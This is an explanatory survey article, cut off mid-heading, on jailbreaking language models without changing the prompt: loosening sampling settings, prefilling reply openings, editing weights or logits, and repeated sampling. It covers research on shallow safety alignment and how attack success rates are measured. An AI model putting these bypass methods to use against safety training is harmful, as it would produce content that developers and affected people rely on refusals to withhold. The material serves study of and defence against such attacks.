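# Jailbreaks that change how a language model decodes or what its parameters do

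## What does it mean to jailbreak a model without changing the prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with violence or fraud, and a *jailbreak* is any technique that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. The familiar jailbreaks change the prompt, which is the text the user gives the model. A user can put the request inside a story, translate it into a language that is rare in the model's training data, or add a string of odd characters to the end.

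Someone who runs the model on their own computer may not need any of that. They can leave the prompt unchanged and instead change the rule that picks each word or the numbers inside the network. Following a prompt through the model helps show why this could work.

### From prompt to text

The program first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Each token has its own *embedding*, a long list of numbers called a vector, and the model adds numbers that mark the token's position. These vectors pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions, and a second operation reworks each position by itself. The vectors that the layers produce are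 the model's *activations*.

At the top of the stack a single vector, $h$, sums up the text so far. The model compares it with a vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the result is that token's raw score, its *logit*:

$$z_v = \langle h, u_v \rangle$$

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u)}$$

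The exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, however silly it would be as the next word.

Training sets the numbers that govern this computation, called the model's *weights*. They include the embeddings, the matrices inside each layer and the vectors $u_v$ at the top. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The same weights and text always produce the same logits, so any randomness comes in after the logits are computed.

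The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program running it then picks one. This step is called *decoding*, which *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the procedures that turn a model's output distributions into output sequences. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Chat systems usually draw a token at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole network again for the next one.

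A few *sampling settings* control the draw. The *temperature* $T$ divides every logit before the softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u/T)}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change. As $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which is greedy decoding again. As $T$ grows, the probabilities even out. Suppose there are only two candidates and their logits differ by 3. The weaker candidate comes up about 5% of the time at a temperature of 1, 18% at 2, and about 0.25% at 0.5.

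*Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. *Top-p* sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold $p$, so the set is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and larger when it is spread over many. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) proposed top-p sampling because text drawn from the full distribution tended to become incoherent. Aboulalaâ illustrates the problem with an example in which implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. A reply of 500 tokens is then almost certain to contain at least one, and the model has to continue from that mistake.

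The difference between temperature and top-k or top-p sampling matters for safety. Temperature makes an unlikely token more or less likely but never rules it out, while top-k and top-p can exclude it completely, and loosening them lets it back in. None of the three changes the network. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI tutoring systems, notes that temperature leaves the model's knowledge unchanged and affects only how decoding explores an existing distribution.

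### What safety training adds

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a *base model*, which has picked up whatever the text contained, including things its developers don't want it to output. Further training then produces the *aligned model*. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes the usual method, in which the model first learns to imitate example replies written by people, and then learns from human judgements about which of several replies is better. The people judging favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless, and being harmless includes refusing instructions that could hurt someone.

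One common form of this last stage has a compact mathematical description. Write $p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gave to reply $y$ on prompt $x$ before the stage began, $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability afterwards, and $r(x,y)$ for a reward that stands in for human approval. Training pushes the average reward up, and charges a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, for drifting away from the old model. If training struck this balance perfectly, the result, which Aboulalaâ states in slightly different notation, would be

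$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

where the divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new model is the old one with its replies reweighted. A harmful answer with a low reward becomes much rarer, but as long as the reward is finite its probability doesn't reach zero. Real training only approximates this optimum, though the softmax guarantees the same thing by another route. So the harmful answer is still somewhere in the distribution. How rare it is, and how easily a change in decoding or weights can bring it back, are matters for experiment.

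A refusal is also text, which the model produces one token at a time like any other reply. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock statement that the model can't help and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained each of four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. When the safety examples used the usual form of refusal, with the statement before the rationale, the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. But it also answered only 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. When the safety examples contained only the rationale, the model answered 71% of the harmless questions and complied with 2% and 6% of the requests in the two harmful sets. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock statement ties refusal to surface features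 of the wording.

A few hundred examples were thus enough to teach models, at least those of this size, to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. Some of the tendency to refuse may exist before this training. *MLLMEraser* (2025), a paper on making models forget, shows the base model Qwen2-VL-7B refusing a sensitive request without dedicated alignment, and describes safety training as strengthening a tendency the base model already has.

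### Changing the question, the settings or the weights

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a notation that separates the kinds of attack neatly. They write a reply as $R = L(P;\phi)$, where $L$ is the system, $P$ the prompt and $\phi$ the configuration, including the temperature and the decoding scheme. An attack on the prompt swaps $P$ for some altered version of it. An attack on decoding keeps $P$ and changes $\phi$. An attack on the weights keeps $P$ too, and puts a different $L$ in place of the original. (Chouldechova and colleagues leave weight attacks out of their own analysis because they need a different set-up. They also count the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, as part of $\phi$. Since that is text the model reads, it fits better with the prompt here.)

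The best-known classification that gives unchanged questions a place of their own comes from Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, who sorted 17 attacks into six families. They first asked whether an attack alters the original question and, if it does, how it produces the altered version. Five families alter it:

- Human-based attacks reuse jailbreak prompts that people have posted online.
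- Obfuscation-based attacks disguise the question, for example by encoding or translating it.
- Heuristic-based attacks breed new prompts from old ones by mutation and random search.
- Feedback-based attacks revise a prompt step by step, guided by a score or by gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move the output.
- Fine-tuning-based attacks train a second model to write the prompts.

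The sixth family leaves the question unchanged and alters only how the model samples its reply. Chu and colleagues call it "generation-parameter-based". An earlier version of the study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), called it "parameter-based". The family's only member, a 2023 attack called Generation Exploitation, ranked third of the 17 attacks by average success rate. Chu and colleagues justify giving this attack its own family by arguing that its mechanism is fundamentally different from the rest.

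The short name can be misleading because "parameter" has two senses. It can mean one of a handful of sampling settings, which anyone operating the model can change between replies, or one of billions of weights, which stay changed until someone restores them. The family in *JailbreakRadar* covers only sampling settings. The paper's scheme has no category for attacks that edit the target model's weights. Its fine-tuning family is for attacks that fine-tune a different model, the one that writes the prompts. Both senses matter here because changing the temperature or editing a weight matrix leaves the prompt unchanged.

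Other surveys group attacks differently. In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort attacks by what the attacker can see or change inside the model, and divide those that need internal access into gradient-based, logits-based and fine-tuning-based. In their survey, "fine-tuning" does mean retraining the target model itself. The logits-based group includes both Generation Exploitation and attacks that read the logits to write a better prompt. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same three groups and rank them by depth, with retraining the deepest and most lasting. These groupings are useful for thinking about access, but they don't separate attacks that change the prompt from attacks that don't. A gradient-based attack, for example, uses the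 network's internals to produce a string that the attacker pastes after the question.

"Encoder" is another word that can mislead. Some language models have one part that reads the input, the encoder, and another that writes the output, the decoder. Most chat models have only the second. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), which sets out the main designs in pseudocode, describes GPT as a decoder-only network that takes tokens in through an embedding matrix and returns probabilities through a softmax. An attack on "the encoder" of a chat model therefore has to mean one of two things. Either the model also accepts pictures, and the attack goes through the image encoder that turns a picture into vectors, or the attack changes the embedding of the text. (The "decoder" in "decoder-only" is the entire network, and shouldn't be confused with decoding, which starts where the network stops.)

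### Access and success rates

These attacks all require access to the model's weights, activations or decoding. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which only lets someone send queries and observe outputs, from white-box access to the weights, activations and gradients. Changing a model matters as much to an attacker as inspecting it, so *white-box access* here means being able to read and change a model's weights, internal activations and decoding. Anyone who downloads an *open-weight model*, one whose weights are public, has white-box access. Customers of a commercial service generally don't, although some services let them adjust one or two settings.

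Studies score these attacks by their *attack success rate*. Chu and colleagues define it as $n/m$, the number of successful jailbreak queries divided by the total. Two choices can change this rate a lot, even when the attack and the model stay the same.

One is the judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where half of the attacks truly succeed on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected measured success rates are still 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge tends to miss successes on the first and to count failures as successes on the second.

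The other is the number of tries. If a request has probability $p$ of getting a harmful answer on any one try, the chance of at least one in $K$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, the chance that at least one of fifty independent tries succeeds is about 39%. This matters for decoding attacks because trying many settings also means drawing many replies. Chu and colleagues collected 50 replies per question for Generation Exploitation and counted the question as jailbroken if any of them succeeded. For the other attacks, they drew one reply per candidate prompt. A success rate is hard to interpret, and harder to compare with another, unless it is reported with the judge and the number of tries.

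### Where an attacker can intervene

Wang and colleagues divide the ways of steering a finished model into prompting, changing its internals, and changing how it decodes. An attacker who leaves the prompt alone can intervene at four successive points in the computation.

1. The input representation comes first. The attacker leaves the words of the request alone and alters the vectors that stand for them, or the vectors an image encoder supplies.
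2. Next come the activations and weights. The attacker can add a vector to the activations, or take one away, each time the model runs, or can change the weights by retraining or direct editing, in which case the change lasts and travels with every copy of the file.
3. Then there are the logits. The network runs as its developers left it, and the attacker raises or lowers the scores that come out, for instance by mixing in the predictions of a second, less careful model.
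4. Last is the choice of token. Here the attacker loosens the sampling settings, or skips the draw altogether and fixes the first tokens of the reply by hand, which is called *prefilling*. The intervention is small, but each chosen token goes back in as input, and the model computes the rest of its answer from there.

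## Why does refusal depend so much on the first few words of a reply?

The opening of a reply affects everything the model writes after it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training relies too heavily on this effect. They argued that the training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, which they called *shallow safety alignment*, so if a reply gets past those tokens without a refusal, the aligned model continues much as the base model would.

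Qi and colleagues tested the models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with either "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. To measure the effect of these openings alone, they started each reply from the corresponding base models with a refusal phrase. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama-2 base model, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for the Gemma base model. Pretraining text contains many refusals, so a base model can continue one when given its opening. A developer could therefore get most of the visible safety by teaching the model only the opening.

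That shows a shortcut exists, but not that real models take it. For this, Qi and colleagues paired each instruction $x$ with a harmful answer $y$, gave the aligned and base models the same first $k-1$ tokens of that answer, and compared their predictions for token $k$ using the KL divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

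$D_k$ is zero when the two models predict the same thing. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

An aligned chat model has also learned to answer questions in a certain tone and format, so comparing it with its base model measures more than differences in safety. A second comparison, in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), largely avoids this problem by comparing Llama-2-7B-Chat with a copy fine-tuned to answer over 95% of malicious questions. Averaged over 500 samples, the KL divergence between the safe and unsafe versions fell as the reply grew longer. The two models also shared more than half of their ten most likely next tokens, and this overlap rose with length.

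Training's concentration at the start of a reply seems to have something to do with safety in particular, even though any reply could go in many directions at that point. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It identifies "junctions" in a reply by their entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens. On harmful requests the junctions were mostly near the beginning, but on ordinary helpfulness tasks they were spread more evenly.

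### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for each stage of safety training. In the imitation stage, the examples never show how to recover from a harmful start, because nobody naturally writes a reply that gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses. In the reward stage, only the model's own replies are scored. Once the model has learned to refuse immediately, its replies almost never begin harmfully, so training never penalizes what it would have written after a harmful beginning.

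Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned the second explanation into a proof. Suppose every complete reply has a harm score, and let $h_t$ be the expected score once the first $t$ tokens are known. The part of the training signal that comes from position $t$ is then

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In words, training pushes on token $t$ only to the extent that the choice of token $t$ changes how harmful the reply will probably be. If the first $k$ tokens already settle the matter, no later choice moves $h_t$, the covariance is zero, and the model learns nothing about safety from those later positions. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. On this argument more data or longer training wouldn't help, because shallow alignment is the best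 solution to the objective that developers set. The proof treats harm as a known score and considers one prompt at a time, whereas real training relies on an imperfect reward model and many prompts.

A related argument applies to the imitation stage. When a model is trained to predict a token it already gives probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit has size $1-p$, which is 0.95 for a token at 5% and 0.01 for a token at 99%. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that a base model becomes confident about how a refusal continues after the first few words, so it has little to learn from the rest. They call this tendency to continue a reply the way it began *autoregressive consistency*, and they prove that the gradients from later tokens shrink as the base model's confidence approaches certainty.

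Real models are not that certain. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, confidence rose sharply after the first tokens, but they describe values of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. Their bound on the late gradients includes a factor of $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is how far confidence falls short of 1. At a confidence of 0.5 that factor equals 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees any shrinkage. The measurements are consistent with the argument, but the proof addresses models closer to certainty.

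### How big the difference is at the first token

If refusal is mostly settled at the opening, it should be possible to measure it there. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, define the *refusal–affirmation logit gap* at the first step of a reply as

$$\Delta_0 = \ell_{\text{refusal}} - \ell_{\text{affirm}}$$

where the first term is the highest logit among a list of words that begin refusals and the second is the highest among words that begin compliant answers. They measured the gap on 520 harmful prompts in small models from three families, before and after alignment. At a temperature of 1 the gap converts directly into odds, because the softmax makes one token $e^{\Delta_0}$ times as likely as the other. The last column below does this conversion.

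| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, aligned | Odds of refusal word over affirmative word, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | about 4.5 to 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | about 330,000 to 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.4 | +14.8 | about 2.7 million to 1 |

Alignment widened the gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of the prompts, depending on the model family. With greedy decoding, the first token was a refusal word on 92.1% to 98.8% of prompts. Both results fit the shallow account well. Even before alignment, the Llama and Gemma models leaned slightly towards refusing.

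The table also shows how much "aligned" models can differ. All three had safety training, but the Qwen model's typical margin is so small that an ordinary random draw will often cross it. Li and Liu caution that the gap measures the margin at the first token, not the whole model's safety. It doesn't show how training affected the rest of the reply, where later evidence starts to complicate the account.

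### What training leaves behind in the rest of the reply

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that safety training is incomplete for the later part of a reply. In their account, the training signal weakens with position, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction while late tokens affect only their own. To find where training was incomplete, they counted *base-favoured tokens*, tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. At the first few positions they found 45 on harmful prompts and 30 on harmless ones. From about the fifteenth position on, the counts were 35 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves.

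This count may not measure incompleteness. When training raises one token's probability, it must lower others, and the lowered tokens are base-favoured by definition, so they could equally be signs that training had an effect. The comparison also used a Llama-3.1 base model and a Llama-3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

The test that Bach and colleagues built on the idea is more informative. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they found the base-favoured tokens at each step and subtracted from each one's logit a penalty proportional to the difference between the two models:

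$$z'_v = z^{\text{aligned}}_v - \alpha\,\big(z^{\text{base}}_v - z^{\text{aligned}}_v\big)$$

This is a form of contrastive decoding, which exaggerates the differences between two models. They then fixed the first four tokens of each reply to get past the refusal. The attack succeeded 47.5% of the time without the penalty and 0.2% of the time with it. Scores on most general benchmarks moved by a point or two, though none of the nine measured whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

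The penalty only exaggerates existing differences between the aligned model and its base model. If the two had been identical after the opening, the penalty would have had no effect there and the attack would have kept working. In the ordinary model, the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later, which is low but not zero. So safety training seems to shift the later positions in the right direction, but too weakly to stop the attack without the penalty.

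*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result. It measures how much alignment lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, baseline training lowered it by 3.3 on average, so the aligned models gave those tokens roughly 1/27 of the probability that the unaligned models did. A staged training schedule increased the average reduction to 9.0, so the depth of alignment depends at least partly on the training method.

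A model's activations also indicate whether a reply is harmful while the model is writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful and harmless replies, and trained a linear classifier on the model's activations at that marker. The classifier told the two kinds of reply apart with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families. The separation grew clearer as the reply went on, though it was much less clear in the activations at ordinary words. Inserting the marker also made well-aligned models start refusing again, which suggests that the classifier wasn't just picking up information the models don't use. Models therefore seem to recognise harm throughout a reply, but not to act on it reliably after the first few words.

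Lyu and colleagues show that outside interference can turn a reply harmful even after many tokens of refusal, so the opening doesn't settle everything. This doesn't contradict Young's proof, which concerns replies a model writes without interference, where a refusal rarely reverses. But it does mean the first few words have no special effect of their own. They matter because the model tends to continue whatever it has most recently been doing, and the opening usually determines what that is.

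None of this shows that safety training affects only style. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, makes the same point about studies that trace refusal to particular components of a network. Those studies suggest that some refusal behaviour is modular, but they do not show that safety is just a filter added at the end.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In principle this gives them time to notice a harmful request and change course, so the opening should matter less. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a classifier to predict, from a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning, whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one reply that ended in refusal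 and one that ended in compliance, the classifier scored the refusal higher 84% to 95% of the time.

They also cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight answers from each point. The answers already mostly agreed with one another after only the first fifth of the reasoning. The text did contain reversals, but about three quarters of them came when the outcome was already nearly fixed. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts.

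On this evidence, the outcome is settled slightly earlier than the shallow account would predict. The first word of the reply predicted almost nothing about the outcome, and the signal in the activations rose sharply as the model finished processing the prompt. Ri and colleagues note that much larger models might behave differently.

Even so, changing the first word can change the outcome. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word cut harmful answers from 49.2% to 20.1% in one model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the other. Longer openings, of up to eight tokens, did no better overall. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a similar effect in the other direction. Reasoning models seldom wrote harmful reasoning,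 but when they did, the final answer tended to become more harmful too.

It's less clear where in the reasoning a weakly aligned model goes wrong. Yang and colleagues found that an internal signal for refusal dropped sharply at the first generated token. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, studied the same two models among others and found the drop in the last few tokens before the answer, after a long stretch in which the model seemed inclined to refuse. They saw little or no drop in better-aligned models. The two groups measured refusal differently, one with directions taken from a related chat model and the other with a classifier trained on refusals, and nobody has yet reconciled the results. If Yin, Leong and colleagues are right, some reasoning models fail late in their reasoning, which the shallow account doesn't predict.

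*SAVeR²* (2026) reports that when a model is trained to reason about safety, its KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety prompts, and takes this as a sign of deep alignment. But Young notes that all positions share the same weights, so training that targets the opening also shifts later predictions, and beyond the harm horizon those shifts are uncorrelated with harm. High KL divergence late in a reply therefore counts as deep alignment only if the model can also recover from a bad start.

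Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, try to use shallowness rather than remove it. They trained models to assess the user's intent and write down a decision before replying. The effect of training was concentrated in that short deliberation. When they forced the written decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe every time, even in models that hadn't yet had the new training. A few tokens still controlled the whole reply, so anyone able to choose those tokens would be able to control the reply.

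## Can changing only the sampling settings make an aligned model answer?

Changing only the sampling settings can make some aligned models answer. With looser settings, several older open-weight models answered most of the questions in a test set without any change to the wording. But the researchers drew dozens of replies to each question and needed only one to succeed, so the result isn't due entirely to the settings. The gain was much smaller on Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1.

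### How a setting changes the odds

Imagine that a model is about to write the first token of its reply and has only two tokens to choose from. One begins a refusal and has a logit of 6. The other begins an answer and has a logit of 2. At temperature $T$, the probability of the answer token is

$$P_T(\text{answer}) = \frac{e^{2/T}}{e^{6/T}+e^{2/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{4/T}}$$

The probability of not refusing is 1.8% at a temperature of 1 and 11.9% at a temperature of 2. It stays below 50% at any temperature, so refusal is always more likely. But safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, so one unlikely draw at the start may be enough for the model to answer.

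Greedy decoding never picks the less likely answer token, and top-p sampling can exclude it too. At a temperature of 1, the refusal token has 98.2% of the probability, so top-p with a threshold of 95% keeps only that token and the model always refuses. At a temperature of 2, the refusal token's share falls to 88.1%. This is below the threshold, so top-p also keeps the answer token if the program applies the temperature first.

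A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of other tokens, and a higher temperature makes those more likely too. If we add 50,000 irrelevant tokens to the example, each with a logit of −10, together they get about half a percent of the probability at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 they get 94%, and the answer token drops from 1.8% to 0.8%. The model then produces mostly nonsense, so raising the temperature can make a harmful answer less likely on any single try.

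### What repeated tries add

An attacker can repeat a request many times. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 2% chance per try becomes about 64% over 50 tries. A model that refuses 49 times out of 50 can therefore look safe when each request is tested once and still answer an attacker who keeps trying.

The formula needs the same $p$ on every try, but in real tests $p$ varies. It changes if the attacker changes the settings between tries, and it differs a great deal between requests. Suppose half the requests have no chance of success and the other half have a 4% chance per try. The average is still 2%, but after 50 tries only about 44% of the requests have succeeded. The tries aren't independent across such a mixed set, because a request that has failed 40 times is probably one of the hard ones and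 will probably fail the next ten.

Sampling more replies also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it sometimes takes gibberish for an answer, one such mistake among fifty replies is enough to count the request as a success.

### The JailbreakRadar test

For JailbreakRadar, Chu and colleagues wrote or collected 160 questions, ten for each of 16 kinds of forbidden content. According to *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, the attack generated 50 replies to each question, each with a different sampling setting, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply succeeded. GPT-4's labels matched human annotators' labels on about 95% of a sample of 640 replies. As a baseline, Chu and colleagues asked each model the same questions without an attack.

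| Model | Baseline | Any of 50 replies | Share of the remaining questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.52 | 0.95 | 90% |
| ChatGLM3 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 68% |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 59% |
| Llama 3 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 8% |

The last column assumes that, under attack, the model still answered every question it had answered before. For the first three models the gain is over 40 percentage points, far more than the margins of error. For Llama 3 it is 11 points, and the baseline alone has a margin of ±13. For Llama 3.1 it is 5 points, with a margin of ±4 on both figures. These numbers don't clearly show that the attack had any effect on the two newer models.

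Many of the questions behind these high baselines are not alarming. Chouldechova and colleagues read through them and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. They also checked the ten questions about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time, and judged that answering would clearly break it for one, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. A model that answers 39% of this set without an attack may be answering only the harmless part, and the totals don't show how many of the questions gained by the attack were harmless too.

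### Separating the settings from the tries

Chu and colleagues compared one reply with fifty, so their test can't show whether the gain came from the settings or from the extra tries. To separate the two effects, Chouldechova and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and the 49 settings from the original 2023 attack, and drew 49 replies from Llama 2 for every combination. They could then compare the success rate of single replies at each setting with the chance that at least one of 49 succeeded.

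On the 13-billion-parameter model, single replies succeeded about 20% of the time at almost every setting, except at the highest temperatures. But the any-of-49 rate rose as the settings became looser.

An average success rate of 20% can arise in different ways. Near greedy decoding, the model gives almost the same reply every time, so about 20 of the 100 requests succeed on nearly every try, the other 80 almost never do, and asking again adds little. A higher temperature makes some of the 20 less reliable and gives many of the 80 a small chance of success. The average hardly changes, but over dozens of tries the requests with a small chance are likely to succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the attack works by combining varied replies with many attempts. The settings may still have some direct effect, since the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single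 reply rose more clearly with temperature.

They also reran JailbreakRadar's 160 questions on the smaller Llama 2 model, drawing all 50 replies at one high temperature. At least one reply succeeded on 83% of the questions, compared with the 72% that Chu and colleagues got from 50 different settings. The two groups used different judges, so the 11-point difference means little. Still, one setting seems to have been enough, though a mixture might work on a few more requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in two families of attacks on the prompt, the best single configuration failed on some requests where other configurations succeeded.

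An attack can also look better than another because it gets more tries. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the 2023 paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on the larger Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. The first attack had 392 replies per request, while GCG had one. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98%.

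An attacker may not need to touch the settings at all. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. With one reply per request, all three of their automated judges found no successes. With 100 replies per request, the results depended on the judge:

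- Matching keywords, which only checks that a reply contains none of the usual refusal phrases, gave 100%.
- A trained classifier gave 80%.
- A language model that scored how specific and convincing the reply was gave 50%.

One of the researchers read the replies and estimated the success rate at about 42%. This check was informal and subjective, but it agreed well with the strictest judge. Some of the other replies counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even 42% is much higher than the single-reply result, and it came from an ordinary setting that many people use without thinking about it.

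### How far repeated sampling can go

Fifty or a hundred tries is a small budget for someone with their own computer. The theory of *best-of-n sampling* concerns what happens as the number grows. Developers normally use best-of-n to improve answers, by drawing $n$ replies and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *LIAR*, turned this around. They had a small language model write $N$ different endings for a harmful request and kept the one that worked best against the target. They proved that the shortfall from the best possible attacker of this kind satisfies

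$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{1}{N-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*, \rho_0)$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution the small model samples from and $\rho^*$ is the one an ideal attacker would use. Doubling the number of tries roughly halves the bound.

The theorem is about sampling prompts. If a similar bound holds for replies, the aligned model takes the place of $\rho_0$. Safety training that makes harmful replies less likely would then raise the KL term, and the attacker would need more tries for the same guarantee. But a bound that eventually shrinks to zero may not help much in practice. With 100 tries per request, Beetham and colleagues succeeded on 97% of requests against Vicuna 7B and on 4% against Llama 2 7B. The 4% is surprisingly low, since Nguyen and colleagues reached 100% on Llama 2, as measured by keyword matching, without changing the request. The two tests used different sets of requests,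 and Beetham and colleagues checked only the first 30 or so tokens of each reply, but neither difference clearly explains the gap.

In *LIAR*, Beetham and colleagues also varied the small model's temperature when attacking Vicuna. At the lowest temperature, 19% of single tries succeeded, and 85% of requests succeeded within 100 tries. These rates were 16% and 99% at a moderate temperature, and 6% and 66% at the highest. More randomness helps over many tries until the individual tries become too poor, much as in the example with 50,000 irrelevant tokens.

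How fast the success rate grows depends on the hardest requests. If one try at a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ tries all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. The average failure rate over many requests often falls more slowly, following a power law such as $k^{-b}$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens when enough requests have a $p$ very close to zero. The easy requests soon succeed, and the remaining hard ones succeed only slowly as $k$ grows.

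Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this idea to predict large runs from small ones. They assumed that $p$ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$ the share of requests that have never succeeded is then approximately

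$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. A small $\alpha$ means many requests with almost no chance per try, and therefore slow progress.

Feng and colleagues compared this with the simpler method of measuring each request's success rate $p$ over 100 tries and calculating $1-(1-p)^N$. At 1,000 tries, the simpler method missed the true rate by 12 percentage points on average, and theirs by 1.7. The simpler method's estimates were too low because it gives a success rate of zero to any request that never succeeded in the first 100 tries. Their tests changed the prompt on every try, so the numbers don't carry over to changed settings. The same error would occur, though, because a request that has failed 50 or 100 times may still have a small chance of succeeding on the next try.

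### Why did the gain shrink on Llama 3?

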